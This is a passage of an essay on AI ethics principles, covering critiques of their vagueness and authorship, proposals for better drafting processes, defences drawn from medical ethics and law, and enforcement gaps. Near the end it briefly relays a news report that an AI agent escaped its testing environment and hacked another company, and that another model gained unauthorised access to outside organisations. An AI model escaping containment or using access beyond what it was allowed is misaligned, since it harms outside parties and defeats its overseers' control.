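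But the same story could be used to defend autonomy, since the mother may have wanted to decide for herself. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a related point by Mensah and van Wynsberghe about Ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". They warn, from an African feminist position, that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu may keep women marginalised.

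African philosophers disagree about autonomy too. Radical communitarians see a person as wholly embedded in the community, as *Autonomy of the child in the South African context* explains, while moderate ones argue that people keep individual attributes such as autonomy within it. An all-African panel with one member from each camp would still disagree about the principle. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* (2024) objects to the assumption that relational thinking is the only African theory worth mentioning.

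The word "autonomy" also has a different emphasis in many AI documents. Floridi and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much decision-making people should hand over to machines. A village that makes its decisions jointly could resist handing them to an algorithm as firmly as any individual could. Jobin and colleagues found 34 documents that mention freedom or autonomy. In some, the words meant self-determination through democracy, and in others they meant the right to form relationships with other people. Carman and Rosman do not reject the whole framework, and elsewhere they argue that another of its five principles, explicability, can serve African interests and values.

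Their argument is most convincing where a communitarian view would change a rule. When only individual consent is required, one person can give a company genetic data that also reveal facts about their relatives. Afrika Techno Policy describes proposals to treat data as a shared resource that people govern together, so one person's consent would not be enough. But it criticizes much of the writing on Ubuntu for praising care, solidarity and harmony without showing what anyone should do differently. Adding those words to a list of principles would not make the list less vague.

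### Men, women and the ethics of care

Hagendorff makes a comparable claim about gender. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in about 80 per cent of the 22 guidelines, and Hagendorff observes that they are among the easiest values for engineers to express mathematically. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that men typically approach moral problems with an ethics of justice, based on rules and rights, while women more often use an ethics of care, based on relationships and people's needs. Hagendorff concludes that the guidelines reflect a "male way" of thinking, and that this is why almost none of them discuss care, help or welfare. The exceptions are AI Now's reports, which place AI within a network of social and ecological relationships.

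The psychological research does not support such a strong conclusion. Gilligan wrote that the moral voice she described was defined by its theme, not by gender. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled more than 100 studies in 2000 and found that women were only slightly more inclined towards care than men. The gap was about 0.28 of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man about 58 per cent of the time. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain why care is missing from nearly every guideline, especially when two-fifths of the named authors were women.

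AI Now is a poor test of the claim because it differs from the other issuers in more than the gender of its leaders. Its researchers study the social effects of AI, while FAT ML grew out of computer science, so professional training could explain the contrast just as well. The ten principles that Women Leading in AI published in 2019 are mixed evidence. Jobin and colleagues cite them for their concern with solidarity, which fits Hagendorff's account, but also for proposing a "Certificate of Fairness", which sounds much more like an ethics of justice. It is also debatable how far the guidelines neglect care, since Jobin and colleagues found well-being, the common good or a similar idea in 41 of their 84 documents.

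Dotan sets the psychology aside and argues that gender probably influences the principles anyway, because it affects a person's experience of power. This is more plausible, since a woman marked down by a hiring algorithm might think of a danger her male colleagues had overlooked. But that argument is about knowledge, and it gives no reason to expect women as a group to favour care over fairness.

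### What users choose

People in one country often take their ethics from another. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* reviewed articles by Chinese academics and found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines, more than half of them to European ones. Forty cited the European Commission's ethics guidelines, 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and 21 cited the most-cited Chinese government principles. These academics were clearly not working from a separate Chinese list, though they may not have agreed with every document they cited.

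*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* tested more directly whether people in different countries want different principles, using a discrete choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants chose between AI systems for medicine, finance and education that differed on the 11 principles from Jobin's survey, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much each principle mattered. This is more informative than asking people whether they value privacy, because participants can't say yes to everything.

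Overall, participants put most weight on privacy, fairness and transparency, and little on sustainability and solidarity. This is close to the order in Jobin's survey of the documents, where the first three are among the five most common themes and the other two are among the three rarest. If these participants had written a set of principles together, it might have looked much like the existing ones.

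The researchers did find that preferences varied significantly between countries and between uses, which supports the view that different authors would set different priorities. But a significant difference can be small, and their summary of the results quantifies only a division by attitude. The researchers sorted participants into four types according to their choices, and the largest, with 47 per cent, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. They call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members leave such matters to regulators.

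The experiment's design made agreement with the documents more likely. Participants could choose only among principles already in the documents, so they could not choose a value that every author had overlooked. They were also choosing as customers, who have an obvious reason to want privacy but less reason to pay for solidarity with strangers. None of the four countries is in Africa or Latin America, the regions with the fewest documents in the surveys.

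### What companies mean by diversity

Companies often say they value diversity in AI, but they may not mean diversity among the people who write the principles. *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics* (Chi, Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) studied 46 public documents from Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, including guidelines, blog posts and training modules. It found that the companies had turned diversity and inclusion into engineering tasks, such as making a dataset more diverse. The documents tended to replace equity (the absence of systematic disparities between groups) with fairness, and they had moved away from the language of civil rights.

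Chi and colleagues see a parallel in the 1980s, when American managers widened "diversity" beyond the groups that civil rights law protected to include differences in lifestyle, dress and opinion. Almost everyone could support diversity in that sense, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that it did little for racial or gender equality at work.

The engineering approach can do some good. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that commercial gender-recognition tools have been least accurate for dark-skinned women. Better training photographs can reduce such errors. But Chi and colleagues found that the three American companies they studied left customers to decide whom diversity and inclusion should protect, and that the companies' AI work seemed to have little connection with their own diversity programmes. Chi and colleagues were interpreting what the companies chose to publish, so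 their study can't establish who took part in the companies' decisions. A company that treats diversity as an engineering problem could make its training photographs more varied while the same few people continued to decide whether to sell the tool to the police.

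## The case for fixing the drafting process

Reformers think vagueness and narrow authorship both come from the way organisations write their principles, and that a better process could fix both. A small group of similar people may never notice that a key word is ambiguous, and a mixed group can miss it too. Lawyers and computer scientists both talk about fairness, for example, but may mean different things by it. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, warns that groups like these can appear to agree while drafting, then run into trouble when someone tries to carry out the text. A process that made them compare definitions before they signed would expose the difference earlier. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of the research literature, also connects the two complaints, suggesting that officials who draft principles may not know much about how developers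 build AI systems, which makes the wording more general.

Process reform is also practical, since an organisation can begin without waiting for a new law or a regulator. The philosopher Ravit Dotan makes the most direct argument for it.

### Why Dotan gives up on a universal list

Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, compared five surveys that looked for themes common to AI ethics documents. Each team found some, but no two lists matched. Finding the themes that the lists share would require deciding which surveys to include and how to group their themes, and researchers could reasonably decide differently. Dotan therefore thinks a unique core set of themes is unlikely to emerge.

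The mismatch between the lists is fairly weak evidence for this, because much of it comes from how each team grouped its themes. The lists also overlap. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, compared four of the reviews and found one principle, justice and fairness, in the core set of every one. But a shared theme does not give a company a rule to follow. As Dotan points out, knowing that most documents mention privacy doesn't settle what a privacy principle should require, or why.

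Even if researchers found a core set of principles, Dotan would oppose adopting it everywhere, because the documents it would come from were written mostly by men in rich countries. People who do not share its values might avoid AI systems built on them and so miss the benefits. A small elite's principles would also govern much larger populations, adding to the elite's existing power.

In a later article, *Focus on the Process*, Dotan concludes that each organisation should write its own principles, based on its own values, as it already does with a mission statement or code of ethics. Investors and regulators would then have no agreed list to judge the principles against, but they could examine how the organisation arrived at them.

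Dotan calls diversifying the authors an excellent idea for other reasons, but she does not expect it to produce the missing universal set of principles. She points out that whoever condenses many views into a few themes shapes the result with their own values. For example, two editors might hear the same hundred complaints about facial recognition, and one might file them under privacy while the other files them under policing. They would then publish different principles.

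Dotan's worry about elites remains even if each organisation writes its own principles, since Kenyans may still have to use a product built on a Californian company's values. The company can protect them only if it consults them while drafting its principles.

### What a responsible process includes

Dotan asks an organisation to take feedback from experts, especially in AI ethics and organisational behaviour, who can help it build on earlier work. It should also take feedback from diverse stakeholders, who can tell it what the people affected by its systems need. Dotan also asks for both the principles and the process behind them to be published, which helps keep the organisation accountable. Finally, the organisation should revise the principles periodically, using new feedback, so that they can change as the technology and its risks become better understood.

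A company that sells software for screening job applicants might begin with its own values and a draft of its principles. A specialist in organisational behaviour could point out that the sales team's bonuses reward it for ignoring the draft. An applicant with a stammer could report that the video-interview tool marks people down for pausing. The company would end up with principles about its own product, a public account of who advised it and what it did with the advice, and a date for the next revision.

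These requirements mainly address narrow authorship. None requires the company to write principles that guide action, so it could meet all three and still publish "we will treat applicants fairly". But writing for one organisation does help with vagueness. Mittelstadt argued that documents become abstract because they try to cover courts, hospitals and advertisers at once. A company that makes only hiring software can write about interviews and CVs. Google or Microsoft would gain much less, because customers use their AI for almost everything.

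### Writing about tensions

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues address vagueness more directly by asking drafters to write about conflicts between values. They call these conflicts tensions, cases where achieving one important value or goal appears to require giving up another. They worry that a list of high-level principles looks like the outcome of a serious debate when its drafters have only postponed the debate.

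In one of their examples, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. But some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors and cannot fully explain how. The committee's rule would keep them out of hospitals even if every patient wanted them. The rule is definite rather than vague, but the committee required explanations without considering the possible drawbacks.

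Drafters who follow Whittlestone and colleagues would start by collecting cases. When Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London on earlier diagnosis of acute kidney injury, the project's aim conflicted with the privacy of patients' data. Other hospitals will meet similar conflicts, so drafters can compare several cases and write guidance for the type. The paper proposes four tensions as especially important:

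- using personal data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
- making predictions more accurate, against fair and equal treatment
- personalising what people see online, against solidarity and citizenship
- automating tasks to make life easier, against dignity and self-fulfilment

The drafters then ask whether a tension is a strict trade-off or results from the limits of current technology and institutions. The court's risk score in the earlier example involves a strict trade-off, because no engineer could make it fair by every measure. But if the score were inaccurate for a small minority because the developers had little data about its members, better data might improve both accuracy and fairness. The court could then wait for better data, or use the score now and accept that it is inaccurate for the minority.

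Someone has to choose between the values in a strict trade-off. Whittlestone and colleagues say that weighing costs and benefits can help but is not enough, because the numbers often depend on unstated value judgements. They call for extensive public engagement, so their proposal also addresses narrow authorship, though only when choosing between values.

A hospital that worked this way might replace "we respect privacy" with "we use identifiable records without consent only to treat the patient concerned, and we accept that some research will take longer". A research team could then tell whether it may use the records, and patients could see that the hospital had accepted delays to some research to protect their privacy.

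Naming a tension is much easier than resolving it, and Whittlestone and colleagues admit that most tensions have no straightforward resolution. A document that only describes a conflict helps readers understand their problem but leaves them to solve it. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) observes that developers may then make different trade-offs when they face the same conflict. For military AI, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, would have an independent ethics board drawn from several kinds of stakeholder interpret the principles. A principle that gives a definite answer may also lose support. Whittlestone and colleagues cite industry promises not to develop autonomous weapons as a model of an action-guiding principle, but note that this one applies to a single sector and has many dissenters.

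### Stix's actionable principles

Stix addresses principles that governments are supposed to turn into policy, and proposes reforms before, during and after drafting. These proposals draw on the work of the European Commission's expert group.

Drafters would first carry out a "landscape assessment", a study of what the technology can do, what the public and policymakers understand about it, and what the law already covers. Stix applies this to the principle that AI should not unduly influence human agency. An assessment might find that no available tool can detect all synthetic audio and video, that the public knows too little about such material, and that a Californian law requires bots to identify themselves but does not cover everything AI systems produce. Drafters who knew this could write a principle about labelling synthetic video, which is much easier to turn into policy than one about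 human agency.

New York City is an example of what can happen without such a study. A 2017 bill set up a task force to review the city's automated decision systems, and critics blamed its weak recommendations partly on a lack of resources for surveying those systems. AI Now argued that any such group must be able to get all the information it needs.

Stix wants a diverse drafting group in which the people most likely to suffer from AI systems have an outsized say. No group can include everyone, so it should also consult outsiders at three points. Before drafting, they can bring up problems the group hadn't considered. Broad questions tend to attract generic answers, but the landscape assessment should help the group ask better questions. Once there is a draft, the group can test the actual wording. After publication, it can find out why people are not using the document or which parts have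 become outdated. How far consultations change a text in practice is an empirical question.

The European group also sought feedback after publishing its guidelines. From June 2019 the Commission tested the accompanying checklist through two surveys, an online forum and day-long interviews with 50 companies. The interviews could show whether a company could use the checklist, but were less likely to show whether job applicants or benefit claimants thought it protected them.

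Finally, the published document should come with tools for putting it into practice and specify who should use them. These include technical tools, such as testing protocols, and organisational ones, such as a safe way for employees to report concerns about a system. A government would receive principles based on evidence about current technology and law, along with the means to apply them and a way to correct them later. The landscape assessment and the tools address vagueness, and the consultations mainly address narrow authorship.

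Stix's main evidence is that the European guidelines influenced policy. The Commission used their seven requirements as the basis for the legal obligations it proposed in 2020 for high-risk AI systems. But this is a single case, which Stix chose partly because it had succeeded. The Commission had also appointed the group that wrote the guidelines, so it might have used them even if the group had consulted nobody.

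Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the process ethics washing, meaning the use of ethical statements to improve a reputation or ward off regulation without changing conduct. Other critics said industry had too much influence. Stix accepts that the membership could have been better balanced and suggests that the Commission directly appoint civil society groups, such as the European Network Against Racism, when open calls leave them out.

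### Separate documents or a common one

Reformers disagree about whether each organisation should write its own principles. Rudschies and colleagues examined 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019, 14 from public bodies, 14 from expert groups and 12 from companies. Freedom appeared as a principle in 10 of the public documents and nine of the expert ones, but in none of the companies'. Dignity followed the same pattern. Five of the companies endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom, so the gap is partly a difference in emphasis.

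Rudschies and colleagues use these figures to criticise surveys that rank principles by how often they occur. Two-thirds of the public and expert documents mention freedom, but adding the companies' documents lowers the share to 47.5 per cent, just below half. Companies can therefore keep a principle out of the "common ground" by not mentioning it. If each company wrote its own document, as Dotan proposes, freedom might be missing from all of them.

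Rudschies and colleagues want public bodies, experts, companies and other members of society to deliberate together instead. They argue that principles based purely on self-interest would fail because the other participants would not accept them. But requiring everyone to accept the result can also help the self-interested, since a company could reject any principle that would cost it money. Rudschies and colleagues want participants to argue only from moral concern for others, but it's hard to see how anyone could make a company do that.

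*From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) also favours a common process, with bodies such as UNESCO or the OECD in a leading role. Like Munn, Yilma warns that companies could define fairness and justice to suit themselves, and blames the lack of widely accepted principles. Yilma looks for lessons in "internet bills of rights", declarations that campaigners and some governments wrote to adapt human rights to the internet. Many split a broad right into narrower ones. Privacy, for example, includes a right to use encryption and freedom from surveillance. Some also give separate duties to states and companies. AI principles written this way would be less vague.

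The same history offers less support for open drafting. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called in 2014 for a "Magna Carta" for the web, and a campaign to crowdsource its text led to the Contract for the Web in 2019. Yilma reports that the Contract seems to have lost prominence since then. Yilma proposes a lasting institution to continue the work, but leaves open who would lead it and how it would operate.

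### Convenient principles from a good process

A company could do everything Dotan asks and still choose principles that suit it. Suppose the hiring-software company consults 40 people and organisations, and 30 of them ask for a human to review every rejection. Human review would be expensive, so the company leaves it out and publishes an attractive list of principles about innovation and respect. Dotan's three requirements don't forbid this, because she lets organisations choose their own values.

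The best reply is that a published process leaves evidence. If the company publishes the 40 responses with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each request, a journalist can see that most respondents wanted human review and can judge the company's reasons for refusing. Without that record, an outsider would see only a list that doesn't mention human review, and the company could say that nobody had thought of it. Periodic revision strengthens the reply, because the company would have to refuse the same request again in public. In *Lessons learned from AI ethics principles for future actions*, Hickok (2020) argues that published principles let citizens and consumers hold an organisation to the values it has announced. A published process would also let them question the values the organisation left out.

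The reply depends on how much the company publishes. A statement that it "consulted widely" would be almost useless, so Dotan tells evaluators to check who took part and how far the organisation considered their feedback. The company can still influence the responses by choosing whom to invite, and Hickok notes that technical experts tend to frame the debate even at public events. If the company invited no rejected applicants, a list of participants would at least reveal that. But the record can't prove that the company was wrong to refuse human review of every rejection, which might cost so much that small employers would stop using the software and go back to a worse method.

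The Dumfries House Principles meet only part of Dotan's standard. Experts contributed, and the Ditchley Foundation published the text. Its director, James Arroyo, expects AI to bring "new opportunities and new dilemmas", but the announcement gives no date for revising the principles. Confidential drafting may have helped company executives speak frankly, but it left outsiders no record of whether anyone proposed a heading on privacy, or who argued against it.

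## The case that general principles already do their job

Dotan, Stix and the other reformers treat vagueness as a fault that better drafting could reduce. Defenders of general principles reply that much of the generality is useful. In their view, a principles document sets out what people should consider, and somebody later works out what it requires in a particular case. The defence depends on somebody doing that work.

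### What Munn's criticism applies to

Munn called AI ethics useless, but most of Munn's examples concern published guidelines. *In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) distinguishes the two. AI ethics is a field of study, in which a philosopher might ask whether rejecting people on the basis of an opaque credit score wrongs them. A guideline is a practical document that draws on such work. If a bank ignores its guidelines, the philosopher's arguments may still be sound.

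Lundgren defends the guidelines in a similar way, arguing that a lack of enforcement is a reason to add enforcement, through law or certification, and doesn't show that the text is at fault. Guidelines can be sound even if people ignore them, but organisations publish them to affect what people do, so a sound text that hardly anyone follows has still failed at its main purpose.

Lundgren also accuses Munn of cherry-picking, and describes a set of guidelines with more than 70 detailed requirements under seven broad principles. One requirement covers the trade-off between how well a system performs and how easily people can understand it. Accuracy may matter more in healthcare, explanation matters more in policing, and recruiters should value both about equally. For Lundgren, a requirement is workable if someone with no training in ethics can tell whether a developer has met it, even if it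 doesn't include a technical design.

This is an argument for keeping the general word "fairness". The court's risk score could not meet every measure of fairness at once, and different measures may suit different uses, so a document that required one measure for all of them would often require the wrong one. Lundgren would keep the word as a name for the value, but also require developers to choose a measure and publish their choice.

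But the requirement on trade-offs only obliges developers to ensure that trade-offs are "appropriately balanced". A company that sells the police a system nobody can explain could still claim that its balance was appropriate. Lundgren accepts that some of this wording is open to interpretation and relies on a reasonable standard to settle it, but someone has to apply that standard. Publishing the choice helps customers who can go elsewhere, but a defendant cannot switch to a court with a fairer risk score. The charge of cherry-picking also applies to Lundgren, because one detailed set of guidelines is evidence of what drafters can do but not of what most of them have done.

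In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) divides the field further and argues that critics often judge one kind of work by the aims of another. A health-risk algorithm can illustrate all three kinds. It estimated how ill people were from past healthcare spending, so it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, who had better access to care.

- In "ethics and AI", people compare a system's tasks and goals with values they already hold. They could object that the ratings are unjust without knowing how the model works. Most principles documents belong here.
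- In "ethics in AI", people build values into the data, the training and the model. An engineer could replace spending with a better measure of illness.
- In "ethics of AI", people study how a system and its setting affect each other. Ratti uses the algorithm as an example of this kind, because the fault was hard to foresee without knowing which patients lacked insurance or a nearby clinic.

Ratti says Munn's complaint about abstraction would be fair if general principles were offered as ethics in AI, where the aim is to build something, but is unfair to principles meant to orient a discussion. People weigh principles against one another instead of simply following them as they would rules. Ratti compares principles to a constitution, which gives general direction and leaves communities to write standards for individual cases. Similarly, a toolkit for engineers need not include a philosophical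 argument for its definition of fairness, because making that argument is other people's job.

The distinction answers the criticism that UNESCO's recommendation doesn't name the error rate an engineer should equalise. It also answers the complaint that principles conflict, since people who weigh principles expect conflicts. It is a much weaker defence of the bank that promised its customers to use AI "fairly" in decisions about them, because the bank made a promise about its own conduct and a customer can reasonably ask what it will do. Munn's criticism therefore applies to only some documents, depending on what the publisher claims for them.

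### Principles and professional culture

Seger argues in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* that principles do two jobs. The better-known one is to provide a starting point for more precise rules. Seger grants that this is slow and difficult, because someone must define the principle, find the situations where it matters, write guidance for each and plan how to enforce it, and people can disagree at every step.

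Seger's main defence is that principles influence a profession's culture. "Do no harm" gives a medical student almost no guidance on assisted suicide, but years of hearing it can change what a doctor notices. Seger argues that the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to change medicine's old culture of "doctor knows best". The law on consent is the same for every doctor, but one who cares about autonomy will check that the patient has understood rather than treat consent as a form to sign. Written rules also leave gaps, and people resent rules whose purpose they don't share. Seger therefore wants principles to supplement regulation, not replace it. She hopes they could weaken the AI industry's habit of valuing efficiency and scale above everything else.

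Seger thinks it matters more that developers keep discussing the principles than that anyone settles how many there are or exactly how to define them. This answers the complaint about vagueness, but it also makes the document less important. A company whose staff never discuss its principles gets no benefit from publishing them, and another company might build the same culture of discussion through good training without publishing anything.

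The medical history is also hard to interpret. American courts already required doctors to obtain informed consent before the best-known statement of the modern principles appeared in 1979, so fear of lawsuits may explain some of the change. Seger's paper is a short commentary, and its claim about AI developers is a plausible but untested prediction.

### How principles work in medicine

That 1979 statement was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. In their approach, now called principlism, people reason from four general principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. They specify and balance these principles case by case. Each is binding unless it conflicts with another obligation. A doctor can't share a patient's records merely because it is convenient, but might have to share them to protect someone else from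 serious harm.

In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp gives an example of specification. A doctor who also does research owes good care to present patients and reliable knowledge to future ones, and these duties can conflict. A hospital could forbid doctors to use their own patients in research. If that rule would stop valuable studies, the hospital could instead allow both roles, provided doctors tell their patients about them and about any conflict of interest. Beauchamp calls specification a kind of invention, since the duty to disclose did not exist before. He would judge the new norm by how well it fits other accepted norms and firm judgments about clear cases.

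Specification came later than the rest of the method. Furlan explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that the first editions of the book relied on balancing, which critics regarded as little more than intuition. The philosopher Henry Richardson then set conditions for proper specification. Anything that satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original, and the narrower norm must add relevant detail instead of simply making an exception. "Respect autonomy", for example, can become a duty to follow the instructions that competent patients left for a time when they could no longer decide. Beauchamp and Childress adopted this approach and kept balancing for the conflicts that remain.

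Furlan doubts that specification avoids the old problem. People can specify a principle in many ways, and to choose among them they seem to need a prior view about which principle matters more. For example, the hospital's ban puts present patients first, while the disclosure policy gives more weight to future ones, and Richardson's conditions do not settle which policy the hospital should prefer.

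In 1990 K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made what became the classic objection, that the four principles are only a checklist of headings for moral concerns and don't guide action. Under "justice", a hospital would consider who gets a scarce organ, but the word does not determine whether the sickest patient, the youngest or the one who has waited longest should come first. A moral rule such as "do not deceive" gives a doctor much more direction. Clouser and Gert also argued that no single theory underlies the principles, so nothing settles conflicts between them.

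Beauchamp largely agrees that an unspecified principle has little practical content, but he does not consider the room it leaves for judgment a defect. He and his critics agree that someone must still specify the principle, but disagree about how much it contributes to the result. The principle at least excludes some results. For example, a hospital that secretly enrolled patients in trials could not call its policy a specification of respect for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Beauchamp and Childress generally absorbed their critics' points into their method, while Gert kept his approach sharply separate.

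Even as a checklist, the four principles of medical ethics can be useful, because a team that goes through them may notice that nobody has asked what the patient wants. A hospital can also turn a principle into a policy that its doctors must follow. Many AI principles documents only state principles, and AI development often lacks institutions like medicine's to turn them into binding rules.

### Agreeing on words without agreeing on theory

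Defenders can also draw an argument from law. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept a statement or an outcome while disagreeing about the reasons for it or its full meaning. People who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action, for example. American legislators have often managed to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what those words require. Countries in Eastern Europe adopted constitutions with abstract provisions whose meaning their citizens then disputed. If everyone had insisted on settling the details first, these agencies and constitutions might never have been created.

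In Sunstein's examples, a shared word lets divided people set up an institution they need, whereas Mittelstadt sees it as hiding their disagreement. They can start working together and put off their disputes until a real case comes up. They also avoid attacking one another's deepest beliefs unnecessarily. Agreement on a word can even help later critics. If a company has endorsed sharing AI's burdens fairly, it cannot easily tell a town whose wells have run dry that fairness is not the company's concern.

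Sunstein only partly supports this case, though, because he is mainly interested in agreement on particular outcomes. People may agree to protect an endangered species even if some value nature for its own sake, others think the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and others think it might yield a medicine. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995), an article on the same idea, describes people who disagree about an abstraction moving to something more particular. Committees that write AI principles often move the other way, towards a word abstract enough for everyone to accept.

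The Dumfries House requirement that a human make any decision to convict is closer to what Sunstein favours. A lawyer could support it for fear of errors, a priest out of respect for human dignity, and a software company to avoid being sued. All three would know roughly what it forbids. Sunstein's argument therefore supports some of the document's practical implications better than its general headings.

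### Rules and standards

Defenders can still argue that general wording takes less work to write and lasts longer. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a judge or other adjudicator sets afterwards. "Lenders must retest their credit models every six months" is a rule, and "lenders must test their credit models responsibly" is a standard. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. A rule can be simple, and a standard can require a judge to weigh a dozen factors, so making a principles document longer does not by itself turn its standards into rules.

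Rules usually cost more to write than standards because someone has to investigate the problem first, but standards usually cost more to use because everyone affected has to work out what they mean. Suppose a regulator would spend £200,000 finding the best interval between tests for a rule, but only £20,000 writing a standard. Each lender would spend £500 following the rule or £5,000 on advice about the standard. The rule costs £180,000 more to write and saves each lender £4,500, so it is cheaper overall once more than 40 lenders use it. Disputes would add to the rule's advantage, since a standard also costs more for an adjudicator to apply.

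This calculation leaves out the harm from a rule that fits badly. A testing rule written for the credit models of 2018 might make little sense for an AI agent that negotiates loans, and the regulator would have to investigate again. A judge applying the word "responsibly" could take the agent into account when a case came to court. General wording therefore makes more sense for new or unusual uses of AI than for problems that thousands of companies meet in much the same form, such as explaining why they refused a loan.

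Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what lawmakers want when they can easily find out in advance what a rule requires. A lender that has to guess what "responsibly" means might test too rarely, or spend money on tests that no judge would require.

### Who decides what an AI principle means

An adjudicator gives Kaplow's standard its content, just as later officials give content to the broad words in Sunstein's examples. A court or regulator can do the same for an AI principle once legislators have written it into law. Bodies other than courts can also do this. The Advertising Standards Authority, which British advertisers fund through a levy, applies a code that forbids misleading advertisements. "Misleading" is a general word, but the authority rules on complaints and publishes its reasons, so an advertiser can look up how it decided similar cases.

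The independent ethics board that Taddeo and colleagues propose for military AI could play a similar role, once it had decided in how much detail to model an AI system's life cycle. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) report in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* that defence organisations have also begun to publish their own guidance on putting principles into effect. A ministry can decide what "responsible" requires and order its staff to comply, although it is then interpreting limits on its own conduct.

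A company that interprets its own principles is in the same position, and it also has profits at stake. It may know its product better than any outsider, and publishing its choices, as Lundgren proposes, would let others criticise them. But the company would still be judging for itself, after the fact, whether its conduct was reasonable.

Beauchamp says that even medical ethics has no authoritative interpreter, so defenders of AI principles need only find someone whose decision the people involved will accept as settling a case for now, not a final authority on fairness. That person would also need to record the reasons for use in the next case.

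When nobody has that role, a general principle stays as vague as when it was published. Suppose two companies that make hiring software both promise to be fair. One adjusts its scores so that equal shares of men and women get interviews, and the other gives identical answers identical scores. An applicant whom one company rejects might have got an interview through the other, yet both companies can claim to have kept their promise. A third company entering the market has no past decisions to learn from, so it pays for its own advice. The drafters saved money by writing a standard, but every company that uses it has to pay to work out what it means. Nobody updates the principle for new technology either.

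Such a principle could still work as a checklist or influence engineers' culture, as Seger hopes. An engineer who had never thought about fairness might start to consider it. But the rejected applicant could not use the principle to show that a company had broken its promise, except in an extreme case.

The Dumfries House Principles are meant to work like a standard, with their content filled in as new dilemmas come up. The Ditchley Foundation could appoint a panel to consider real cases, such as a data centre in a dry region, and publish its decisions with reasons. Companies would be free to ignore the panel, but one that did would be rejecting a specific finding about one town's water, and could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody had settled what "fairly" meant.

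## The case that enforcement and incentives are the real problem

Even if a representative group of citizens had written the Dumfries House Principles, and engineers and planning officers could tell from the wording exactly what to do, a company could still ignore any principle it found expensive. Some critics think companies would do so often, because a better drafting process improves the text without changing what a company gains by breaking a principle.

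### What doctors have and AI developers lack

Mittelstadt argues that the four principles of medical ethics depend on conditions that AI development lacks: common aims backed by duties to patients, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can hold doctors to account.

Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health, and they owe patients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in their interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Employers pay the company that makes hiring software, and its managers owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. The applicants the software scores may never learn the company's name. Mittelstadt argues that ethical decisions then become a competition between interests. Hospitals also have budgets, and private companies develop many new treatments, but strict regulation limits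 how far they can put money ahead of patients.

Better drafting could not create this duty. A company's principles might put applicants' interests first, but a manager who acted on that at great expense would still have to answer to the shareholders. The law has changed a little since 2019. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced models must notify the European Commission about them, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they pose. These duties do not oblige a developer to put any particular user first.

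Better drafting can't easily give AI a professional history like medicine's. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt mainly with professional conduct, and it now contains detailed opinions on many kinds of practice. Scandals prompted some of the biggest changes in medical ethics. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the American research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines, often work in large teams, and may never see the people their decisions affect, so it is harder to say what a good developer would have done than what a good doctor would have done.

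AI has had more failures to learn from since Mittelstadt wrote. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Such incidents could prompt developers to set firmer professional standards. But the medical profession's reform after Tuskegee also took an act of Congress, the National Research Act of 1974.

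Better drafting could help most with the third difference, the lack of methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors follow hospital policies that already take the four principles into account, so they seldom consult the principles at a bedside. Ethics committees help with hard cases. Software designers have methods for bringing values and affected people into their work, but Mittelstadt says researchers have tried them mostly in universities. It is also hard to tell from these methods how far a finished product reflects the values discussed. They take time and money, so a company may drop them when a deadline approaches.

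Stix's tools and Whittlestone's tensions are attempts to fill this gap, and the EU has since tried to do so on a much larger scale. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. They missed their August 2025 deadline. Legislators then postponed the requirements, partly so that companies would have the standards first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. A lack of detailed standards can therefore delay enforcement, since even a regulator that can impose large fines needs to know what to check. This complicates the claim that enforcement is the real problem.

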